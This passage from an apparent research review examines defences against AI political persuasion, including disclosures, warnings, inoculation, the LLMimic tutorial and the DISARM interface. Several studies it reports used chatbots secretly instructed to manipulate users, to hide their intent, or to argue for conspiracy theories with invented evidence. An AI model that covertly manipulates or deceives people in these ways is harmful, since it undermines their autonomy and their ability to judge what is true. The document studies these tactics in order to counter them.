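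Reactance may still have played a small part. People who saw the disclosure were 0.15 points angrier than those who saw no notice, which would be statistically significant if it were the only test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't measure whether people felt a threat to their freedom. They asked about anger and counterarguing only after the final attitude ratings, so the study can't establish that counterarguing caused the drop in persuasion.

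Some people may also have been persuaded but not wanted to admit it. Someone who has just read that a chatbot was instructed to change her opinion may feel foolish reporting that it succeeded. Wood and Quinn's participants who felt gullible changed their views early for much the same reason. The extra disagreement in the transcripts came before the final ratings, so at least some of the resistance was probably real. A survey a month later that didn't mention the chatbot would be a better test.

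If counterarguing is the main cause, a persuader can't get around a disclosure just by being more polite, since people weren't angry. It would need arguments that survive scrutiny. An LLM with web access rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so the disclosure made people resist arguments built mostly on true claims. That resistance may be reasonable, since a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead.

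### A warning about chatbots in general

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning about LLMs. Before the conversation, they told some participants that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning didn't mention the chatbot that participants were about to use, so it is easier to provide than a notice about a particular chatbot's instructions, which somebody would have to reveal.

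In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The final score combined four attitude questions with a choice of which of two charities should get $100. The warning reduced this score by 1.81 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the other, 1,216 Americans each discussed one of 15 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty, gun checks and the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

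Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This more specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.50 points, which was not detectably more than the general warning did. Naming the chatbot's side probably added little because it became obvious after a message or two. But each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

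Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The British study found a similar reduction with a different warning, different models and mostly different issues.

I would treat this percentage as less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pool raw points instead of percentages, the reduction is 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.42 points in the groups without a warning. The two methods weight the issues differently, and the 8.42 is itself very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34). But a quarter also understates the reduction in real persuasion. The chatbots nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, so some of the 8.42 points is the usual drift of extreme answers towards the middle, which no warning could remove.

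The warning didn't noticeably damage trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group, and the confidence interval (−2.35 to 0.69) includes zero. Participants seem to have become warier of a chatbot arguing about politics without becoming much warier of chatbots in general. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also made people resist a chatbot giving them honest help.

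### How much protection is left outside an experiment

The chatbot in the British experiment moved people by 6.3 points even with the disclosure. Professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, without any such disclosure. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbot, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive. It still suggests that a strong AI persuader can lose half its effect and remain useful to a campaign. Participants in the American election experiment also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so its effect of 2 to 3 points may already include a similar reduction.

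The choice of policies probably matters less for the size of the reduction. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr split their 60 policies by how persuadable people had been on them before, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half and by 7.6 in the more persuadable half. They also estimate a reduction for all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence than 60 separate estimates would be, because their method pulls each estimate towards the overall average.

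The older research suggests that warnings should work better on issues people care about. Participants in the British experiment rated the importance of their assigned policy at only about 43 out of 100, and the warning worked anyway. If a chatbot argued for closing someone's local hospital, a disclosure might provoke much more resistance, perhaps even the reversal that Petty and Cacioppo found. But a busy person reading messages on a phone is more like the distracted participants, for whom warnings did nothing. Long, rapid replies from a chatbot might distract people in a similar way.

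In daily use, many people wouldn't read the notice at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made participants stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and even then only 79% of those who saw the intent disclosure correctly remembered it. Among people who took it in, the estimated reduction was larger, about 8.6 points. They expect the effect to weaken as users get used to such notices. Longer training might hold up better than a notice, and *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people became less susceptible to AI persuasion after playing the part of a model in training.

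Disclosure could also have a larger effect than these experiments show, because participants had to talk to the chatbot whatever they thought of the notice. Only five of the 1,025 people who reached a card quit while it was on the screen, but they were being paid to continue, whereas a voter can delete a campaign's text. In the earlier example of a texting campaign, conversations added 0.08 attitude points across the electorate and irritation subtracted 0.03, for a net gain of 0.05. If a disclosure halved the effect of each conversation, the net gain would fall to 0.01. If it also discouraged a quarter of those who would have replied from doing so, the net gain would be zero.

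### Who would have to disclose

EU law already requires political advertisers to disclose more than the AI Act requires of chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that under Regulation 2024/900, political advertisements must carry a notice that identifies them as political advertisements and names the sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose its audience, recipients must also be able to learn the main criteria and logic behind the choice. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying the same reasoning to them, so that a persuasive chatbot would have to disclose its purpose and instructions as well as the fact that it is an AI.

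Naming a sponsor would reveal less than the card in their experiment did. Most voters could guess the purpose of a chatbot from a major party, but they would learn much less from the name of an unfamiliar group called something like Citizens for Better Housing. Neither experiment tested a notice that gave only the sponsor's name, so it is unclear how much of the effect such a rule would achieve. It is also unclear which part of the British disclosure caused the effect, because people learned at the same time that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, how it would do so, and that it had been instructed to hide this. The last point may have made the chatbot seem especially untrustworthy, and a campaign that told its chatbot to be open would have no such instruction to disclose.

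Whoever writes a disclosure also decides how much it reveals. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to signals from a user's body, notes that a notice can name a tactic without revealing when or how the system uses it. An operator could go further and describe a persuasive chatbot as a neutral guide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A company that hosts a model could in principle compare a campaign's disclosure with the campaign's instructions to the model. That check would be hard to carry out on a covert foreign operation running a downloaded model on its own computers.

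General warnings avoid this problem because a school, broadcaster or phone company can give them without the operator's help. But Orchinik and Rand gave theirs immediately before the conversation, and a warning heard in a classroom may not come to mind two years later when a friendly stranger texts about a ballot measure.

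## Whether people can be inoculated against AI persuasion

Inoculation is meant to last longer than a warning given just before a conversation, like the one Orchinik and Rand tested. People first see a weak form of an argument or tactic with its refutation, which prepares them to resist the strong form days or weeks later. The method works in the laboratory on beliefs people have never had to defend. It is much less clear whether it works on political opinions, or against a persuader that can produce a new argument whenever the last one fails.

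### McGuire's experiments on unquestioned beliefs

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He compared an unquestioned belief to a person raised in a germ-free environment. Most people have never heard anyone argue against brushing their teeth, so they are confident that they should brush but have no practice in defending that belief. An inoculation message first makes people realise that someone could attack their belief, a realisation researchers call threat. It then presents weak counterarguments and refutes them.

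McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the theory on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He chose four health beliefs that students accepted as truisms, such as the belief that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some students read a refutation of two counterarguments, such as the claim that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities. Others read only reasons in favour of the belief. They then read an attack that developed two counterarguments in detail, either the ones they had seen refuted or new ones.

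| What students read | Average belief (1 to 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same counterarguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new counterarguments | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supporting reasons, then attack with new counterarguments | 11.25 |

Refutation protected students almost completely against the counterarguments it covered, but not at all against new ones. Supporting reasons did little on their own, but combined with a refutation they helped against new counterarguments. McGuire thought the refutation shook students' confidence enough to make them take the reasons seriously. In two earlier experiments, refutation alone protected people against new counterarguments when the attack came two days or a week later. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their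 own reasons.

The basic inoculation effect has been replicated. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, who read the attack on their belief two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated students and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting reasons. Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the fall seen in untreated students, an effect of about 0.4 SD. Part of this advantage came from the inoculated students' slightly lower starting point, and after the attack their average belief was only 0.60 points above that of the untreated group.

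Fransen and colleagues also had trouble finding truisms. In their pilot test, none of the beliefs from the original experiment scored high enough to count as one. McGuire doubted that his results would apply to controversial beliefs, because people who know that others disagree already have a reason to look for supporting arguments, and might avoid refutations that remind them of the other side's case. Most campaign issues are controversial in this sense.

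The failure against new counterarguments is a particular problem with AI. McGuire's attacks contained two counterarguments each. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and could choose them in response to what the person had just said, so nobody could refute them all in advance.

### Teaching people to recognise tactics

Most recent research tries to avoid this problem by inoculating people against tactics instead of particular claims, which researchers call prebunking. Someone who has learned to recognise a false dichotomy, which presents two options as if they were the only ones, should be able to spot it in an argument about vaccines or tariffs. Fransen and colleagues point out that, unlike McGuire's method, prebunking does nothing to strengthen the belief under attack. It relies on people rejecting a message once they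 recognise the tactic, but they may still be influenced.

The best-known example is Bad News, an online game in which players take the role of misinformation producers and learn their techniques. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Basol and colleagues in which 196 people rated tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Ratings of false tweets fell by 0.60 SD more among Bad News players than among Tetris players. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) reports that such a game helps even when the misinformation seems to come from a publisher that shares the reader's politics.

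Videos can reach more people than games. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022) describes five short videos developed by Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, each about a technique such as emotionally manipulative language. In a field test, 90-second videos ran as YouTube ads and reached about 5.4 million users, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). Viewers who answered a test question within a day correctly identified the technique about 5 percentage points more often than users who had not seen the video.

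This cheap intervention slightly improves people's ability to recognise a technique, but that may not improve their judgment of what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

Few studies measure how long the effects of inoculation last. Of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 tested people immediately. A 2025 paper in *Nature Communications* found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded faster. The effects seem to fade in large part because people forget, so reminders help. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation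 Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary of that paper, recommends a follow-up to strengthen memory about ten days after the first treatment. Protecting voters through a months-long campaign would probably take several reminders, and people might tire of them as they do of campaign messages.

### Better judgment or more doubt

Someone who believes fewer false posts after playing a game may have become better at telling true from false, or may just have become harder to convince of anything. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains how signal detection theory separates these two changes. In this case, a hit is a true post that the reader believes, and a false alarm is a false post that she believes.

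The table shows invented results for a reader who judges 100 true and 100 false posts.

| | Before the game | After: stricter threshold | After: better discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts believed (hits) | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| False posts believed (false alarms) | 40 | 26 | 26 |
| Correct judgments out of 200 | 130 | 129 | 144 |

Both changes reduce belief in false posts from 40 to 26, so a study that used only false posts couldn't distinguish them. The stricter threshold doesn't improve the reader's overall accuracy, and it makes her much less accurate when most posts are true. If 95 of every 100 posts were true, she would judge about 56 of the 100 correctly instead of 70.

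Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, in *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. They found that players called more items false, including true ones, but got no better at telling true from false. They argued that prebunking games mostly have this unwanted effect.

Graham and colleagues reached the same conclusion from four small replications of the Bad News experiment, with 353 Canadian students in total. They used eight true tweets because Basol and colleagues had used only three. After the game, belief fell by 0.58 SD for false tweets and 0.51 SD for true ones. The data favoured, by about eight to one, the hypothesis that the game did not improve students' ability to tell true tweets from false ones.

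Supporters of prebunking replied with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). It applied the same theory to 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment. *AI Watchdog* cites it as evidence that inoculation doesn't cause general distrust. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the analysis, helped create Bad News.

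The results on discernment are easier to reconcile than those on doubt. An analysis of 37,000 people can detect a slight improvement that a study of 353 students would miss, and the replications' figures are consistent with one. But doubt increased in all four replications and in the critics' reanalysis, so the increase is hard to dismiss for Bad News. Other interventions may avoid this increase. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players discern better when they also practise and get feedback. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that stressed accuracy left judgments of true statements practically unchanged. But its benefit was small, as it improved judgments of only one kind of false statement, those in favour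 of delaying climate action, by 0.11 SD.

Getting better at telling true claims from false ones would not help people much against a chatbot that mostly tells the truth, like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A voter who could do this perfectly would still accept almost everything the chatbot said, and she might never hear the facts on the other side. To resist it, she would have to notice that it was choosing facts that favor one side, or become more reluctant to change her mind at all.

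### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM*, published in April 2026, tests LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial that explains where an AI's persuasive answers come from. Players take the role of a model and go through three stages of training. They predict the next word in a text, then answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Some exercises concern persuasion. For instance, players produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

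The experiment randomly assigned 274 Americans to either LLMimic or a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no specific cause, and one helped participants book a hotel while promoting certain options as "featured". Participants knew that no real money would change hands.

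| Share persuaded | History video | LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Gave money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Chose the promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three scenarios | 59.4% | 48.2% |

LLMimic reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% after adjustment for participants' backgrounds (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). The effect was not statistically significant in any single scenario. The overall gap of 11 percentage points is slightly inflated because more of the LLMimic group happened to get the chatbot that few people paid. Weighting the scenarios equally across the two groups gives a gap of about 9 points.

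The tutorial seems to have made people resist good causes as well as bad ones, since the share who donated to charity fell too. The average amounts, counting people who gave nothing as zero, are more encouraging. Charity donations averaged about $50 with LLMimic and $47 without it, while payments to the chatbot with no cause averaged $11 with LLMimic and $20 without it. But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot, so the drop in payments could easily be chance.

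It is unclear why LLMimic worked. It raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The tutorial may have worked mainly as a forewarning, since participants learned that LLMs persuade and manipulate just before talking to one that tried to persuade them. Researchers could test this by comparing the tutorial with a version that leaves out the material on persuasion, or by waiting a few weeks between the tutorial and the conversation. The delay would also show whether the effect lasts.

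### Exposing tactics during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to push participants towards a harmful belief or decision, for example by encouraging risky investments.

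Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted the chat after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might influence the reader, and described the hidden goal it could serve. Participants could also open a summary of the tactics used so far.

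People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those who used DISARM moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%, or 0.50 SD. The true reduction may be larger. Participants chose from topics on which they had given some of their lowest ratings, and very low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If this drift was about 3 points, DISARM blocked almost all of the persuasion. If it was 6 points, the chatbot pushed DISARM users slightly away from its position. The size of the drift is unknown because the experiment had no group that talked about something unrelated.

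DISARM is only loosely a form of inoculation, because it explains the real tactics after people have met them. That order may not matter much, since refutation in McGuire's experiment worked as well after the attack as before it (12.31 compared with 12.16). DISARM also resembles the intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, but it adds repeated reminders attached to particular phrases. Smith and colleagues tested all of DISARM's parts together, so the first notice alone might account for much of the effect.

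The transcripts again suggest that users argued more than they got angry. Of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, 28.4% disputed the substance of the advice, 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives and 0.7% were hostile. Another 40.5% showed no resistance. Users who went along with the chatbot more often also shifted more towards its position, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

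DISARM would be hard to use outside an experiment, mainly because its tags came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that named its tactic, and the interface took the tag from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, an LLM classifier's agreement with human coders was at most 0.11, and the two coders' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. A campaign has no reason to share its chatbot's plans, so an independent tool would need much better detection. Even a good detector would find little to tag if a chatbot relied on accurate but one-sided evidence.

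### Whether ordinary use teaches resistance

Everyday use of chatbots may teach some people to resist persuasion without training. Regular users see chatbots make mistakes, flatter them and argue confidently for opposite conclusions, so they might learn to discount what a chatbot says. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) reports learning effects among people who judged AI-generated content on a platform called JudgeGPT, and suggests that repeated exposure may itself inoculate them. But recognising AI content is a different skill from resisting its arguments. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised the chatbot as an AI even without a label, and it still persuaded them.

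Very little direct evidence exists on whether experience with AI protects people from persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* provides the best available data, having recorded how often participants used AI on a seven-step scale. Each step up multiplied the odds of persuasion by 0.98, which is practically no effect, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.77 to 1.25). Over the three steps from using AI monthly to using it several times a day, that interval is consistent with anything from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. Expertise in AI did not reliably predict persuasion either.

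Contrary to the hypothesis, participants who did more negotiating, selling or marketing at work were easier to persuade. Their odds of being persuaded were about a quarter higher for each step on a seven-point scale of such experience. This is only a correlation, and such people may simply be more willing to say yes, but it gives no sign that familiarity with persuasion protects people from it.

Frequent users are not immune. More than half of the participants in the DISARM experiment used AI daily or almost daily, and participants without the interface moved by 15.3 points. The effects of AI persuasion have also not obviously shrunk as chatbots have spread. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a larger average effect in their 2026 experiments than in their 2025 ones. However, resistance could have grown but been outweighed by improvements in the models. Researchers could separate the two by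 having the same model argue the same issues with a new sample of people every year.

Ordinary use also lacks most of what makes inoculation work. A chatbot that fixes a spreadsheet doesn't threaten any of the user's beliefs or show her how to refute an argument, and its usefulness may make her trust it more. Users also get little feedback about persuasion. If a campaign's chatbot changes a voter's mind about trade policy, she may never learn what it left out, whereas a shopper who falls for a sales pitch finds out when the product breaks.

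## Distrust of AI as a limit, and its cost to honest information

People who never learn to spot AI persuasion may still come to distrust AI, especially if politicians they support call it biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans. Of the people they recruited, 93% believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could while staying truthful.

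Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased in an unspecified way despite their designers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The facts and photographs were genuine, but the researchers selected them to make Altman look like a Democrat to some participants and a Republican to others.

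Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no accusation, by 0.93 among those who read about the training data, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The longer accusation therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Of the people who read it, 22.1% abandoned the misconception altogether, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no accusation. The true reduction in persuasion may be larger, because some of the change was probably the usual drift towards the middle of the scale. If drift accounts for 0.2 points in each group, the longer accusation reduced the real effect by 34%.

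The notice about unspecified bias made almost no difference. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, which mentioned that people can prompt an LLM to manipulate its users, did reduce persuasion. The two experiments used different topics and models, but the contrast suggests that people discount a chatbot more when they suspect a motive than when they only expect mistakes.

People who read the longer accusation also wrote more and argued more, and they showed little sign of dismissiveness in the transcripts. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the accusation made them defend their own party's side. If so, its effect should have been largest among strong partisans and people who most disliked the other party, but the researchers found no significant difference for either group. The participants may just have had a good reason to check the arguments of a source they thought was slanted.

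Some of the distrust spread beyond the conversation. The longer accusation made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions (by 0.20 SD), less supportive of politicians using AI to research policy (0.24 SD) and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general (0.10 SD). Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust, but the two results are compatible. If trust scores in their experiments had an SD of 25 points, their confidence interval would include a fall of 0.09 SD.

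Such accusations could spread widely, because most participants who saw none had no strong opinion about the politics of LLMs. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and a campaign called QuitGPT urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The chatbot in this experiment was used to correct false beliefs, so the accusation left people with more of them than they would otherwise have had.

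### How much a distrustful listener should discount

A simple model shows how much distrust should reduce the influence of a source. Suppose a voter thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears a source assert it. She thinks the source is sincere with probability *s*. A sincere source sometimes makes mistakes, so it asserts the claim 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. An insincere source always asserts it. By Bayes' rule, her belief after hearing the claim should be:

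*(0.9s + 1 − s) ÷ [(0.9s + 1 − s) + (0.3s + 1 − s)]*

If *s* is 0.5, this comes to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.65), or about 59%.

| Probability that the source is sincere (*s*) | Belief after hearing the claim | Rise from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 0.8 | 68% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 59% | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 52% | 2 points |
| 0 | 50% | 0 points |

Reducing *s* from 1 to 0.8 cuts the source's influence by about 30%, close to the effect of the accusation in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Their participants may not have reasoned this way, but mild suspicion would be enough to produce a reduction of that size.

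The claim never pushes the voter's belief below 50%, however low *s* falls, because an insincere source would assert it whether or not it was true, which is no evidence either way. The claim would backfire only if the voter thought the source preferred falsehoods. For example, if insincere sources asserted every false claim but only 60% of true ones, an *s* of 0.1 would lower her belief to 40%. That is an odd assumption about a campaign, which has no reason to avoid true claims that help it.

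Distrust also limits what a source can gain by saying more. Suppose the source answers three separate questions about the same conclusion, and every answer supports it. A fully trusted source would raise the voter's belief to 96%, but a source with an *s* of 0.5 would raise it only to 63%. Further favourable answers would lower it slightly, because a source that never concedes anything looks increasingly insincere. This limit applies only to claims that the voter has to take on trust. A fact she can check or an argument she can follow herself can persuade her no matter who supplied it, which may be why the accusation against ChatGPT removed only about a quarter of ChatGPT's persuasive effect.

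Listeners discount an honest source in the same way if they can't tell it apart from the others. With an *s* of 0.5, a sincere source's true claim moves the voter by 9 points instead of 25. Similarly, readers between the world wars who had learned to distrust propaganda also doubted some true reports. A source can regain trust by doing something that an insincere source would not do. In the model, only a sincere source declines to assert the claim, so when a source declines, the voter's belief falls to 12.5% however suspicious she was. A chatbot that admits when the other side is right could earn trust in a similar way, at least until campaigns instruct their chatbots to make small concessions too.

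### Whether distrust protects the truth

Discounting would do less harm if people distrusted false arguments more than true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four relevant experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM argued either for it or against it. In most of the experiments, the researchers allowed the LLM to lie. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the LLM argued for, in points on a 0–100 scale.

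| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them, even when most of their evidence was invented. When Gemini 3 Pro argued for a theory, it raised belief by 16 points, although an automated fact-check rated 88.6% of its claims as false.

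The participants showed little sign of noticing the deception. In the first experiment, they rated the LLM as equally unbiased whichever side it took. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among people the LLM had argued into a theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). In the first two experiments, participants also rated the LLM's arguments more favourably when it promoted the theories, although across all four experiments combined, they rated the debunking arguments slightly more favourably.

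People who trusted AI more before the conversation moved further, whether the LLM argued for a theory or against it. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the estimated gap between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 5.4 points wider. Someone who distrusts AI is therefore harder both to mislead and to correct. Distrust didn't seem to turn people against the LLM's position. Even among the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, the gap was 17.5 points in the direction the LLM argued.

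Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points per standard deviation of use. This is some evidence that ordinary use makes people more resistant, though frequent users differ from other people in many ways. The small LLMimic experiment could neither confirm nor rule out such an effect. Frequent users were also harder to persuade with true arguments.

People were more selective about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they were to share them. The share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after an LLM argued against it, but rose by at most 8.8 points after an LLM argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with claims that might be false when their reputation is at stake. Even if an LLM convinces people of a falsehood, they may therefore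 be reluctant to spread it.

Corrections also helped. Afterwards, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the LLM had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants believed the second chatbot just after learning that the first had deceived them, so the deception can't have caused much general distrust. In ordinary life, few people who hear a falsehood get a full rebuttal within minutes. Even after the rebuttal, these participants were about 6 points more inclined to believe the theory than people who had heard only the case against it.

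The accuracy instruction limited false persuasion far more selectively than distrust did. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, but it debunked them about as well as before. Asked to promote a theory under this instruction, it failed to argue for it in 14.8% of conversations and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect by presenting true facts misleadingly. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was asked to promote in 62.5% of conversations and lowered average belief by 14 points. These safeguards depend on whoever supplies or instructs the model, and a propagandist can choose a more compliant one.

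Efforts to make the public more careful can reduce belief in accurate information, as distrust can. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These interventions reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical, including of accurate information. Lin and Zhang found that AI labels can likewise lower belief in true posts.

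*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cautions that some of this scepticism may come from study design, for example when participants see more false items than true ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) is more encouraging. A briefing on misinformation raised the chance that people would rank a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, although the study's main measure of discernment did not improve significantly.

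### When people forget why they doubted a message

Distrust of a source may also fade faster than the effect of its message. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues surveyed American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film's effect on opinion was larger after nine weeks than after five days, which the researchers called the sleeper effect. One explanation was that soldiers had at first discounted the film because of who made it, then forgotten the source but remembered the content. In later experiments, people could often still name a distrusted source, so Hovland proposed instead that the source no longer came to mind when they thought about the topic.

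The effect proved hard to reproduce. In 1974, Gillig and Greenwald did not find it in seven tests with 656 people. Greenwald and other colleagues then ran 17 more experiments, described in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988). They concluded that the effect appears reliably when people note a message's main arguments, learn only afterwards that the source is unreliable, and immediately rate how trustworthy it is. Their explanation is that the message and the reason to doubt it act like two opposing messages, and the doubt fades faster.

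*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 sets of results from people who had a reason to doubt a message. The table compares their later change in attitude with that of other groups.

| | Change in agreement over time (SD) |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| Reason to doubt given afterwards, to motivated and able readers | +0.25 |

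On average, agreement with the position of a doubted message rose no more over time among its readers than among people who had read no message. The effect of doubted messages held steady while that of trusted messages faded, so the advantage of a trusted source shrank. The pooled results also count against opinion reversal. In all but one comparison, people who read a doubted message agreed with its position at least as much as people who read no message, and in the exception they agreed less by a negligible 0.02 SD.

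The timing of disclosure matters for rules on AI. A sleeper effect is unlikely if a notice at the start of a chat warns people before they read the arguments. But if journalists reveal weeks later that a popular account was a campaign's bot, its followers have already absorbed the arguments. An interested reader might reject them at first and gradually drift back towards them.

People also seem to pay little attention to whether information comes from an AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on six websites, three written by AI and three by humans. In a surprise test soon afterwards, participants recognised most of the statements but had no measurable memory that any had come from an AI site. They hardly remembered the individual sites either, so they may have had no reason to care where the trivia came from.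 Such forgetting will matter more as people get more information from chatbots. In an American survey that Metzger and colleagues cite, 17% of respondents, and 24% of the youngest group, consulted chatbots when looking for information.

Forgetting a source doesn't always make people more trusting. In *Coping with high advertising exposure*, people who could not remember where a statement came from tended to guess that it was an advertisement. Forgetting also may not explain every delayed rise in belief. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes a study in which sensational headlines made readers doubt an article at first, but two weeks later they believed it more, even those whom the researchers reminded of the headline.

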